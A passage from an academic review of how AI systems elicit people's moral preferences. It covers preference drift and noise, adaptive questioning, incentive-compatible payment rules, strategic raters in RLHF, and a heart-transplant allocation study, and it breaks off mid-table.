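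The researchers divided participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. The 147 people who were stable on both counts came to rely more on the features that mattered most to them. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features, and their weights shifted a lot. Part of that shift comes from how the researchers measured it. They added up the changes from one session to the next, so the total could only rise, and models fitted to 60 noisy answers would differ somewhat even if the person never changed.

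Two other results are more convincing evidence of drift, because noise alone wouldn't produce them. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, although the correlation was only −0.12. For the least stable group, in three of the four tests, a model trained on one session made more errors the later the session it was predicting. Some people's weights probably drift within two weeks, but the evidence suggests that noise is a larger part of the problem.

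Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had the highest error rate for people whose answers were least stable, 16 percentage points above the rate for the most stable group.

Even when someone's preferences have genuinely changed, it is unclear which ones an AI system should follow. A person who uses fewer features in later sessions may have worked out what she cares about, which would make her later answers better, or she may be tired, which would make her earlier answers better. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't show which preferences to follow, because they don't record why the preferences changed.

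Interviews can record people changing their moral views. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports on 20 people who each talked through three kidney allocation comparisons. Four of them changed their view on whether a feature was relevant while explaining their choices. One had ruled out working hours but then found herself swayed by them, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because they seemed to indicate quality of life. She had thought of a reason she hadn't considered before, so her change of view wasn't a slip or a passing mood.

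### Simulated respondents with unsettled values

Keswani and colleagues (2024) used simulations to test how such behaviour affects adaptive questioning. In each setting, 50 simulated respondents answered 5 to 50 questions comparing options with 3 to 15 features. Except in the tests of other decision rules, a respondent's utility was a weighted sum, with each weight drawn at random between −1 and 1.

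The researchers compared two active methods with random questions. The *version-space* method fits a boundary between the two answers and asks about the pair closest to it. *Bayesian active learning by disagreement* picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, as ADO does. Each method chose from 1,000 candidate pairs at every step. All three used the same linear model for the final estimate, so they differed only in how they chose questions. The main measure was how many of 1,000 new comparisons the model predicted correctly.

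With stable weights and no errors, both active methods beat random questions in every setting. The researchers then broke one assumption at a time.

| What respondents did | Result compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changed weights after 10 questions, 5 features | Bayesian method fell back, then led again within 10 to 20 questions; version-space method recovered more slowly |
| Changed weights after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Both active methods often tied or lost for the rest of the survey |
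| Followed if-then rules (a small decision tree) | Bayesian method slightly ahead with many features; both tied or lost with few |
| Let one feature's importance depend on another | Both ahead if there were few such interactions; the lead shrank as they increased |
| Used features missing from the survey | The lead shrank as more features were missing |
| Made random errors after weighing the options | Bayesian method ahead even with a lot of noise; version-space method only with a little |
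| Drew slightly different weights for every question | Both tied, except when the variation was small |

Active learning did worst when preferences changed late and there were many features. Some respondents dropped every feature but one, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. The switch to new weights was the hardest to recover from. When people kept four features instead of one, both active methods recovered well. By question 30, an active method has asked mostly about choices that were nearly tied under the old weights. The linear model counts those answers as much as the new ones, and 20 more questions may not be enough to outweigh them.

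Only the new weights count as correct in these results. If the respondent simplified her rule because she was tired, the slow recovery would be an advantage.

The table's two kinds of noise are hard to compare directly. Errors made after weighing the options had a standard deviation of σ in units of utility, while each of the d variable weights had a standard deviation of σ/√d. Since every feature ran from 1 to 10, the variation in weights shifted the comparison between two typical options by about 4σ. Respondents with variable weights were therefore about four times as noisy at the same σ, which may account for part of active learning's poor result.

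Another, more basic reason is probably that an algorithm can reduce the effect of a fixed amount of noise by choosing options that differ a lot on several features but are nearly equal overall. If people's weights vary, though, larger differences between the options also add noise. This matters for kidney allocation, where the repeated surveys suggest that people's errors depend on how close the options are but don't rule out that their weights also vary.

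The simulations leave out some things that could make adaptive questioning better or worse. The researchers chose when preferences changed, regardless of the questions asked, so the simulations can't show whether a sequence of questions causes a change. Each simulated respondent broke at most one assumption at a time, although a real person might follow if-then rules, change her mind and make mistakes. The features had no meaning, and weights between −1 and 1 imply that half of all people would count a longer life against a patient, so a real survey could start from a better prior. Keswani and colleagues also suggest comparing adaptive questions with a curated list that had been informative for earlier participants, which would be a harder comparison than random questions.

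### Models closer to how people decide

If the model is wrong, a better one would need to represent the kinds of reasoning found in the kidney interviews. Some people considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Others counted waiting time only once it approached the five to ten years that patients typically survive on dialysis, or cared about dependents only if they were young. Several dismissed small differences.

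Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, start from a few rules that a person's choices might satisfy. One is that the order of the two options shouldn't matter. Another is that the chance of choosing A over C should follow from the chances for A over B and B over C. A third is that the effect of changing two features should follow from the effect of changing each alone. With a technical condition about continuity, they prove that such choices must have the form:

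P(choose A) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)] )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, and σ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic. Each function hᵢ describes how the person reads that feature. If every hᵢ is a straight line, the model is the usual weighted sum. If h is 0 for no dependents and 1 for one or more, it is the yes-or-no rule from the interviews. Relaxing the third rule allows one feature to change how a person reads another.

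The researchers tested the model on the recorded answers of 55 people from the two kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues. It correctly predicted 90% of new answers in both studies, while logistic regression predicted 90% and 89%. On simulated people who followed rules from the interviews, the model scored 89% and logistic regression 85%. The model's main advantage is that it shows the rules. For one participant, it found that extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents, a rule that logistic regression can't represent. Its accuracy for her was 78%, compared with 76% for logistic regression, a difference well within the margin of error.

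The form of the model may matter more in an adaptive survey than the small gain in accuracy suggests. Most of the pairs were random, and many would have been easy under either model. An adaptive survey asks more questions about close calls, where the two models are more likely to disagree. But Cousins and colleagues trained on 70% of each person's answers, in studies that asked for up to 600, and didn't test whether a few dozen adaptive questions could recover the same rules.

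Their model also gives each patient a single score, which excludes one of the rules that people described. One interviewee said she went by years of life gained, and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and three patients would gain 10, 14 and 18 years and have two, one and no dependents, respectively. She would choose the first patient over the second and the second over the third, because in both cases the years are close and she would go by dependents. But she would choose the third over the first, because they differ by eight years. No set of scores can produce that cycle, so a scoring model would treat some of her choices as noise even though they follow a consistent rule.

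*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses *computational rationality*, a theory in which people make the best choice they can with limited mental resources. In the paper's model, a person has only a noisy sense of how good each option is, so she also compares the options feature by feature. She treats two options as equal on a feature if they differ by less than some tolerance, much like the interviewees who dismissed small differences.

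The theory explains why an irrelevant option can change a choice. Someone might prefer a trip to Paris over one to London, both with free coffee, but switch to the London trip when the same trip without coffee is added as a third option. The London trip with coffee is clearly better than the one without, and a person unsure of her own valuations can reasonably count that in its favour. Under the standard *Bradley-Terry* model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability, the switch would have to be treated as an error.

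De Peuter and colleagues replayed an adaptive survey using the recorded choices of 75 people, who had each ranked hundreds of sets of properties by value for money. At each of 25 steps, the computer picked the recorded question with the highest expected information gain and looked up the answer. After the first question, the new model predicted the remaining choices significantly better than Bradley-Terry at every step. This is better evidence than a simulation, because the answers came from people whose decision rules nobody knew. However, the choices weren't moral judgements, and the original researchers had designed the questions to bring out the effects the model describes. Those effects typically need three options, while most surveys of moral preferences offer two.

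Some moral views can't be learned from pairwise comparisons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants two groups to receive nearly equal shares, with slightly more for group A. When she is asked about a single case, she doesn't know what will happen in the others. If she averages over the possibilities, she leans slightly towards A every time. A model that looks at each case separately can fit all her answers perfectly and conclude that A should always win, which is close to the worst possible outcome by her own standard. Better questions of the same type wouldn't help, because her answers don't show that she wants the shares to be nearly equal. This is a reason to ask about the results of a whole policy, as the heart-transplant study did.

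### Undecided answers and repeated questions

Designers can also change what people are allowed to answer. Flanigan and Si reanalysed the transcripts of the kidney interviews and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 participants. Their model separates two reasons for it:

support = Σⱼ ωⱼ |Δⱼ|  and  balance = Σⱼ ωⱼ Δⱼ

Here ωⱼ is the weight on feature j, and Δⱼ is the difference between the options on that feature. A person is indifferent if the total support is low, and conflicted if the support is high but nearly cancels out. Suppose that two features each have a weight of 0.5. If the options differ by 0.1 on one feature and not at all on the other, the balance is 0.05 and the person is indifferent. If they differ by 0.8 on one feature and by 0.7 in the opposite direction on the other, the balance is also 0.05, but the person is conflicted.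 A standard choice model uses only the balance, so it predicts the same answer in both cases.

In simulations, a Bayesian active learner assumed that 40 simulated people settled every close call with ordinary logistic noise. When the people instead tossed a coin, went by their most important feature, or favoured the patient most like themselves, the error in the estimated weights was 14–24% of the maximum possible. The resulting decisions lost only 0.5–2.6% of the available utility on average, but 17–39% in the worst single case. How much harm forced answers do therefore depends on whether the weights matter in themselves or only for making good decisions, and on how bad a rare mistake would be.

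Letting people say they were undecided made learning much faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. With forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these respondents broke ties exactly as the learner assumed. Discarding the undecided answers gave an even larger error, 0.34. An undecided answer is informative because the learner can infer from it that the weights nearly balance, whereas a choice shows only which side is heavier. Letting people specify which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference.

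These simulated people reported indecision according to a formula whose form the learner knew. Real people may press the button to avoid a hard question, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge, and the learner would then wrongly infer that they found the options nearly equal. Still, the result suggests that near-ties can be useful even if people don't answer them consistently.

For high-stakes decisions, Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions on different days, but a few repeats won't reveal much about one person. Someone who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time will give the same answer twice in 76% of cases. Even if she were asked four questions twice each, her answers would show no inconsistency a third of the time.

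The choice of questions to repeat also matters. People often reverse their answers on near-ties, so a reversal there is weak evidence of anything. On an easy pair, where people are 99% consistent, a reversal suggests that the person has changed her mind or misread the question. An information-gain rule would not normally select such a pair again, so a designer who wants to detect change has to reserve some questions for it.

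If the survey does detect a change, Keswani and colleagues suggest dropping the early answers or giving more weight to recent ones. This helps if people are still forming their views at the start, but makes the results worse if they get tired towards the end. It also reduces the efficiency gains expected from adaptive questioning. If an adaptive survey asks 30 questions and discards ten answers, the remaining 20 must be more informative than 30 answers to randomly chosen questions for the adaptive survey to be an improvement.

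### Whether the questions create the values

All of these repairs assume there is something stable to measure, even if people report it badly. A more fundamental objection is that people partly construct their preferences while answering. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence for this from psychology and economics. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. Their preferences can depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and survey answers depend on the order of the questions. After choosing, people often come to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less.

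That last effect is strongest when the original preference was weak or uncertain, and those are the preferences an adaptive survey is designed to ask about. If a respondent has no settled view on how many years of waiting one dependent is worth, her first answer may be close to arbitrary. If making that choice then strengthens the preference, her later answers will agree with it, and the algorithm will report a precise weight that she didn't have before the survey.

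Both fixed and adaptive surveys may shape people's values, but in a fixed survey researchers can separate the effect of question order from the effect of values by giving different people the same questions in different random orders. In an adaptive survey, the next question depends on earlier answers. Two people with the same views may answer differently when two options seem almost equally good, then see different questions and end up with different estimated weights. Researchers could not tell from the data whether the survey had helped create that difference or whether it existed beforehand.

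The problem may be limited. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants to abstract values, with values the most persistent. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which people's values stay fairly stable while the way they apply them varies. If so, the questions may change how much weight someone gives to a year of waiting without changing her belief that fairness matters. An adaptive survey is also shorter, so its questions have less time to change anyone. Some construction of preferences is welcome, too. The interviewee who talked herself into counting working hours had arguably improved her answer by thinking about it. The objection is stronger where an arbitrary early choice determines the result than where the questions prompt people to reflect.

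The size of the effect is unknown. No published experiment appears to directly test order effects in adaptive elicitation of moral preferences, although one may have been missed. The replayed survey of De Peuter and colleagues can't measure this effect, because people had given all their answers before the algorithm reordered the questions. The closest human evidence is Li and colleagues' finding that longer adaptive surveys about money could predict behaviour less well, but the questions in those surveys also got harder.

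Keswani and colleagues call for studies in which people answer both active and random questions. A test of order effects would need one more group, whose members each answer the sequence that the algorithm chose for somebody else, so that their own answers don't affect which questions come next. If everyone then answered the same fixed set of pairs, that day and again a week later, researchers could see whether the adaptive group's answers had moved further apart than other respondents' answers, and whether the difference lasted.

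## Theory and experiments on strategic answers

Adaptive questioning can also give people a reason to lie, because the answer to one question affects which offers come next.

### How an early lie can pay

Economists usually pay participants by picking one question at random at the end of the experiment and carrying out the participant's choice. If the list of questions is fixed, honesty is the best strategy, because each answer affects only its own question. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, give a two-question example in which honesty is no longer the best strategy because the second question depends on the first answer.

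Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a person thinks it is to rain tomorrow, and her honest estimate is 30%. She first chooses between $1 if it rains and $1 if it stays dry. To narrow down her estimate, the experimenter then asks her to choose again, this time offering $0.75 for the weather she picked and $1.50 for the other. Each question has an even chance of determining her payment, and she wants to maximize her average winnings.

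| First answer | Value to her | Best second answer | Value to her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: $1 if dry | $0.70 | $0.75 if dry | $0.525 | $0.6125 |
| False: $1 if it rains | $0.30 | $1.50 if dry | $1.05 | $0.675 |

The lie costs her 40 cents on the first question and gains her 52.5 cents on the second, so her average winnings rise by 10%. If only the second question counted, lying would double her winnings. The lie also ruins the measurement, because the experimenter will conclude that she puts the chance of rain between 50% and 67%.

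Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 10% would win more on average by being honest (about $0.79, compared with $0.73), because the false first answer costs her more. The lie earns more than honesty for anyone whose estimate is between 20% and 50%. Strategic errors therefore depend on what people believe, and asking more people won't average them out.

### Correcting the lie or removing the motive

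Echenique and Prasad also show that an experimenter can sometimes infer the true answers from the false ones. Suppose a coin toss pays $10 or nothing. The experimenter offers a person $1 instead of the toss, then $2, and so on until the person accepts. Someone who values the toss at exactly $5 loses nothing by refusing $5, and gains a chance of receiving $6. They prove that, under certain conditions, she will overstate her value by one step, so the experimenter can correct for it.

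One of those conditions is hard to meet. If every question asked is equally likely to count, as is usual, she should hold out until the offer reaches $10. She then has a one in ten chance of getting $10 and otherwise gets the toss. This strategy is worth $5.50 on average, compared with $5.17 if she stops at $6. If utility follows the standard power formula, everyone whose true value is between $2.50 and $5 should also hold out for $10, so the experimenter couldn't tell them apart.

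The theorem avoids this by requiring that the final offer become much less likely to count the longer the person holds out. With ten offers, the chance must fall at least twentyfold each round to meet the theorem's condition. In this example, cutting the chance by slightly more than half each round would be enough, but even then someone who accepts $6 has at most a 3% chance of receiving it, so she has little reason to think carefully.

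Binary search needs fewer questions but creates a similar problem. Suppose offers can run from $1 to $7 and a person values a lottery at $3. If she answers honestly, the computer offers her $4, $2 and $3 for it. She accepts the first and third, and a randomly chosen question is worth $3.33 to her on average. If she pretends to value the lottery at $5, the offers are $4, $6 and $5, and her average rises to $4.67.

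Echenique and Prasad solve this by basing the payment only on where the search ends, using the same falling probabilities as before. The person still overstates by about a step, but the experimenter keeps the efficiency of binary search. For an honest person, or one who miscalculates slightly, the estimate would be off by about one step, which is acceptable if the steps are small.

For utilities that are weighted sums, they describe a method in which answering honestly is always best. The experimenter lists many possible sets of weights and pairs each with the outcome that someone with those weights would like most. The person compares the outcomes in turn, keeping her favourite so far, and receives the final winner. A false choice can only leave her with an outcome she likes less. However, the list grows exponentially with the number of weights. For six weights that add up to one, in steps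 of 0.1, it has 3,003 entries.

The results are much better when the unknowns are beliefs about an event that the experimenter can later observe. The algorithm for this case keeps track of all the beliefs that fit the answers so far, turns two of them into bets, and has the person choose between them. The bet for a belief β pays β_i / ‖β‖ if event i happens, where ‖β‖ is the length of β as a vector. The experimenter pays out the last bet chosen. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 30% expects 0.762 from the bet for her own belief, 0.729 from the one for a 10% chance, and 0.707 from the one for 50%. By the last question, both bets are close to the one for the belief she has claimed, so if she has lied, she expects to earn less than she would from the bet for her true belief.

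For n possible events and an error of ε, the number of questions grows with n^(3/2) log n log(n/ε), compared with n log(n/ε) for separate binary searches that people can manipulate. Requiring that people gain very little from lying can raise the number further. Echenique and Prasad describe the increase as subpolynomial, but by these formulas it is a factor of about √n log n, which is modest for three or four events and larger for many. The more serious obstacle for value elicitation is that the payment depends on an outcome the experimenter can check, such as whether it rained, and the right weight for fairness can't be observed.

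### Payment rules that backfire

All these results assume that people can see which answer serves them best. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested that assumption for the *binarized scoring rule*, a popular way to pay for honest reports of beliefs. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants were told the chance of red and had to report it. A report of q gave them a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue.

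If an event has an 80% chance of happening, an honest report wins 84% of the time. Reporting 70% wins 83% of the time, but it raises the chance of winning if the event doesn't happen from 36% to 51%. Some people evidently found that trade attractive. Researchers told two groups that honesty gave the best chance of winning, but showed only one group the chances of winning for each report. In that group, 41.5% of reports were false, and the false reports tended to be too close to 50%. In the other group, only 21.7% were false. When people who saw the figures also had a calculator that worked out their overall chance of winning, 32.5% of reports were still false.

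*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and found the same bias. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review, concludes that the incentives in the most popular belief elicitations discourage honest answers.

Echenique and Prasad's bets use a different rule, but it also penalises small lies only lightly. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 30% but reports 40% loses less than 2% of her expected payment. Their proof that people can't gain much by lying therefore doesn't guarantee that people will be honest.

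### Manipulation in BROAD and DOSE

In practice, people may find it too hard to lie profitably. Ray, who used BROAD to sort people among theories of risky choice, argues that a participant would have to realise that the questions depend on her answers, work out which false answer would help, and consider the gain worth the effort. The first question in his experiment shows how hard it is to find a helpful false answer. One gamble had a 90% chance of losing $10 and a 10% chance of winning $10. The other had a 50% chance of losing $20, a 49% chance of winning $5 and a 1% chance of winning $50. The second has the better average payoff, but it is hard to tell whether choosing the first would lead to better offers later.

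To find the most that anyone could gain by lying, Ray simulated a participant who knew which questions each series of answers would lead to. Over ten questions, this participant earned only 8% more than one who always chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Lying also becomes less worthwhile towards the end, when few later offers remain to improve, so the last answers are mostly honest. In this analysis, the algorithm chose the wrong theory only 6.6% of the time.

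Ray then told 30 participants that the algorithm adapted to their answers and that they might be able to exploit it. They earned $9.00 on average, compared with $9.44 for 27 people who hadn't been told. This is weak evidence that manipulation doesn't raise earnings. Earnings varied so much that the standard error of the difference is about $2.50, while a gain of 8% would have been only about 75 cents. Detecting a gain that small would take more than 2,000 people in each group.

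Most participants said that they hadn't tried to manipulate the questions, and the few who had tried found no effective way to do it. Simulated manipulators look like one type of person in the early rounds and another at the end, but the real participants didn't show this pattern. Those who knew about the algorithm didn't take noticeably longer to answer either. However, BROAD classified more of them as maximising their average payoff, though the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and some said that knowing about the algorithm had led them to choose that way. This suggests that explaining an adaptive method could change people's answers even if nobody manages to exploit it.

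To discourage strategic answers in their DOSE surveys, Chapman and colleagues didn't tell participants that the questions were adaptive. They also capped the top prize at $7 in every second question on risk, which limited how much an early lie could improve the next offer. They argue that members of the public had little chance of working out the procedure from only ten questions on each topic.

Where manipulation is more likely, the simplest remedy is to draw the question that counts from all possible questions, including those the computer never asked. If the draw picks a new question, the person answers it then. This prevents an early lie from improving her chances, but it also makes her answers during the survey unlikely to count. BROAD asked 30 of 31,626 possible questions, so the chance that one of those 30 answers counted would be about one in a thousand.

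A second remedy is to estimate the person's preferences from all her answers and use that estimate to choose for her in a question she hasn't seen. Every answer then affects her payment, and honesty is best if the model is correct. If it isn't, she may do better by giving false answers that lead the computer to choose what she wants. As a third remedy, Ray suggests making the early questions more likely to count. This increases what she can expect to lose by lying early, but gives her less reason to take care over the later questions.

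Chapman and colleagues also suggest adding manipulation to the model as one of the theories the algorithm tests. This would require a formula for how manipulators answer.

### When people care about the result

Most of these remedies change how people are paid. Someone who answers a survey about transplant policy may care a great deal about the policy, even if she receives the same fee whatever she says. She then has a reason to exaggerate, even if the questions are fixed in advance, because her answers affect the final average.

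Suppose five people want equity to have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 in an allocation policy. The mean is 0.20. If the last person reports 1.0 instead of 0.4, the mean rises to 0.32, which is closer to what she wants. If everyone reports whatever brings the mean closest to their own ideal, the first four report 0, the last reports 1.0, and the mean is 0.20 again. The policy here happens to be the same as if everyone had been honest, but four of the five people would appear not to care about equity at all.

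Taking the median instead removes the motive. The median of the honest answers is 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 if the last person reports 1.0. She could change it only by reporting less than 0.2, which would move it further from her ideal. This works as long as each person prefers results closer to her own ideal. The drawback is that sincere strong views have no extra effect on the median either, so it would still be 0.2 if she really wanted a weight of 1.0.

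In the heart-transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights of 26 people. One person who raised a weight from 0.1 to 1.0 would have raised the average by 0.035, slightly more than the standard error from having so few respondents. Switching to medians is harder when there are several weights, because the medians may not add up to 1. If three people each give 0.8 to a different goal and 0.1 to the other two, the median for every goal is 0.1, for a total of only 0.3. Rescaling the medians would let a person's answer about one goal affect the weight on another, which could bring back a motive to lie.

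### Strategic raters of chatbot answers

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same problem in a kind of training used for chatbots, where a system learns from people's comparisons. A method is *strategyproof* if answering honestly is each person's best strategy, whatever the others do. They prove that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof.

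Their example has two raters and two possible answers. For illustration, suppose the first rater cares only about detail and the second only about tact. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on tact. The system adds up the raters' utilities, which gives 1 for A and 0.75 for B, and chooses A. But if the first rater reports her liking for detail truthfully and pretends to dislike tact just as strongly, A's total falls to 0.5 and the system chooses B. Her utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

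Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no method can prevent this in general without risking a large loss of utility. With k people, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and both can give very poor results when people disagree.

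To get around this, they add an assumption about which policies are possible and use medians. Their algorithm estimates each person's weights from her comparisons, along with a margin of error, and takes the median for each weight separately. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. With d weights and n comparisons per person, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly with √(d/n). If everyone is honest, the shortfall from the best policy is at most about:

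√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

This formula leaves out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the important policies. With six weights, 26 people and 40 comparisons each, the second term is about 10, so the formula guarantees nothing if utilities run from 0 to 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 400,000 comparisons per person. The formula is an upper limit, so the algorithm might do much better in practice, but the paper contains no experiments.

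The added assumption is also a poor fit for allocation problems because it requires that a policy can set each feature to any level in its range without affecting the others. In transplant policy, more of one good outcome can mean less of another, which is why people need weights. Under the assumption, the best policy sets each feature to one end of its range, depending only on whether that feature's median weight is positive or negative.

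Other researchers have proposed paying raters to be honest or giving more influence to raters who prove accurate. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. Rewarding accuracy works only if there is a correct answer to compare with, and questions about values rarely have one.

### How people treat algorithms that learn from them

Ordinary users change their behaviour when they think an algorithm is learning from it. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people who used it for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second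 group 6.4, although the player chose songs at random for everyone.

The researchers also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest only that the study was about the general public's taste. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average and skipped more songs within the first five seconds. They also clicked more on other controls, which the instructions hadn't mentioned, so they weren't simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

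A higher number of likes doesn't mean that any of them were insincere. The clearest evidence of false answers comes from a survey afterwards, in which some people said they mislead algorithms in everyday life. One said that during the experiment itself they had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated, to hear similar bands. Others said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many of the same kind. Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the responses, and about 47% described such strategies, but that figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten attempts.

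These listeners were mostly trying to help the algorithm understand them, and their answers affected only their own recommendations. People who disagree about a shared policy have more reason to mislead. The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that the public won't notice an adaptive method, because a brief description of the algorithm changed what people did, and many arrived with their own theories of how such systems work.

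### Adaptive surveys about shared policies

An adaptive survey about a shared policy could make lying easier. Suppose a binary search first asks the person who wants an equity weight of 0.4 whether her weight is above 0.5. If she falsely says yes and then answers honestly, her estimate ends up just above 0.5. If she keeps giving the higher answer, three questions place her above 0.875. A Bayesian method that allows for errors would give less weight to a single false answer, but it cannot guard against someone who consistently answers as if her weight were 1.0, because those answers fit the model perfectly.

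Ray's test for manipulation would probably miss a respondent who lies to change a policy. His simulated manipulators lie early and become honest when few offers are left to improve. Someone who wants to change a policy benefits from lying until the last question, so she looks like a sincere person with extreme views. A respondent whose answers shift during the survey may still be making up her mind, as some people did in the kidney interviews.

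The median still removes the motive to exaggerate a single weight when the questions are adaptive. If the survey measures honest people accurately and treats each person separately, a lie can change only the liar's own estimate. Some adaptive methods don't treat people separately. Kim and colleagues, for example, use earlier participants' data to build the prior for later ones, so a group of early respondents could influence which questions the computer asks later participants and how it interprets their answers.

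The guarantee from Kleine Buening and colleagues doesn't directly apply to an adaptive survey with several weights. Their limit on the gain from lying depends on how well each person's comparisons cover the possible policies. They note that people can't affect this coverage because the comparisons are fixed in advance. In an adaptive survey, each person's answers determine what the computer asks next, so she could steer the questions away from a weight she wants to leave uncertain.

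None of the experiments described here tests this situation. Ray's participants answered adaptive questions but had no stake in a shared policy, and Cen and colleagues kept the songs random to separate the effect of people's beliefs from the effect of what they heard. It is therefore unknown how often people with a stake would lie in an adaptive survey, or whether they would lie more than in a fixed one. An organised group can more easily study a fixed list and coach its members on it, but each member needs to give fewer false answers to manipulate an adaptive survey.

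## Studies that elicit values from people for AI systems

In the heart-transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues carried out every step from asking adaptive questions to producing an allocation policy, so it is a good test of whether the method works for values that affect other people. In several other recent trials, language models asked the questions or helped people think about their answers.

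### Asking about the whole system

The American transplant system now ranks lung patients by a score that adds up points for several attributes, and it is considering the same for hearts. To set the points, it surveyed people, showing them pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance from the donor, and asking which should matter more. Zilberstein and colleagues object to these questions, as they do to questions about single patients, because both ask about means instead of results. Someone who wants patients with blood type O to have a fair chance can't easily tell how many points would achieve that, because the result also depends on who else is waiting and which hearts arrive. A computer can calculate the number of points if it is given the goal.

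They therefore asked about six results of the system as a whole:

- the years of life that each donor heart adds, compared with leaving the recipient on the waiting list
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year after joining the list
- the share of listed patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate among patients from economically distressed communities
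- the transplant rate among patients who are hard to match because of their blood type or antibodies
- the average distance a heart travels

Each question also converts the differences between the two options into numbers per year, such as 692 fewer deaths.

Asking about results avoids Flanigan and Si's objection to questions about single cases, but a weighted sum still can't represent a wish for two groups to receive nearly equal shares. The sum increases by the same amount when a disadvantaged group's transplant rate rises from 60% to 70% as when it rises from 50% to 60%, even if 60% would already match everyone else's rate.

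### From answers to weights

The first phase is the cutting-plane method described earlier, starting from equal weights. The answer "too close to call" is especially useful because it leaves only the thin slice of weights that would make the options nearly tied. The phase ends after 30 questions, or sooner if the remaining weights are close enough together. For one respondent, it ended after 17 questions.

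The second phase, sieving, works out a person's weights by finding her favourite set of results. This is possible if every set has the same overall size, meaning that the squares of its six scores add up to one, because her favourite is then the set whose scores are in proportion to her weights. With two outcomes and weights in the ratio 3 to 4, for example, the scores (0.6, 0.8) are worth 1.00 to her, (0.71, 0.71) are worth 0.99 and (0, 1) are worth 0.80.

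The computer therefore filters candidate sets of results, starting with millions. It first deletes those that her first-phase answers rule out, then uses the same answers in each round of filtering to delete more. Once only a few are left, she compares them directly.

In the simulations described earlier, the combination of the two phases also needed fewer questions than a method based on minimax regret.

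### How well the weights predicted people's answers

The researchers shared the survey with members of academic communities, and 26 people finished it, answering about 40 questions on average. Each person then answered ten more questions chosen at random, and the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of those answers exactly. Twelve of the 260 answers were "too close to call", an answer the weights almost never predict exactly. Without those, accuracy was 80.0%.

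Zilberstein and colleagues also report an accuracy of 91.2%, but this counts a wrong prediction as right if the model scored the two options within 0.1 of each other. That allowance is generous, because the difference between current practice and their optimised policy is only 0.133 on the same scale.

The held-out answers also show that the algorithm's guarantee didn't hold for these people. The algorithm guarantees weights within 0.05 of the truth if no answer is wrong by more than a set margin, which was 0.01 in the survey. In that case, no held-out answer should have contradicted the model by as much as 0.1, but about 6% of the clear preferences did. In the simulations, noise of up to 0.1 led to errors of nearly 0.35 in the weights. The 40 questions are therefore the number the algorithm needed to meet its stopping rule, and the weights may be much less accurate than that rule implies.

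It also isn't possible to tell how much the adaptive questions helped, because no comparison group answered random ones. The researchers don't report how well equal weights or the group's average weights would have predicted each person's answers. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across people, so a trial would need about 170 people in each group to detect a five-point advantage over random questions.

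One comparison does support the weighted sum. Thirteen respondents had explained at least one of their choices in writing. The researchers had three language models predict each person's ten held-out answers from their other answers and explanations. The models got 64.6% to 73.1% right, and 72.3% to 79.2% when they also saw the fitted weights. The weights alone got 82.3%. The best language model got only four fewer of the 130 answers right, so this isn't strong evidence that the weights are better, but the explanations didn't help any model beat them. Two of the three models were small, and a stronger one might do better. The models also had to learn from questions that an algorithm had chosen for fitting a weighted sum.

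### What the optimised policy gains

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts using the average. The network learned to imitate the best possible allocation for January to March 2019, which a program had computed with advance knowledge of every donor and patient. The researchers then tested the network in a simulator, using real records from April to December.

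| Outcome | Range in the questions | Average weight | Current practice | Most life years first | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
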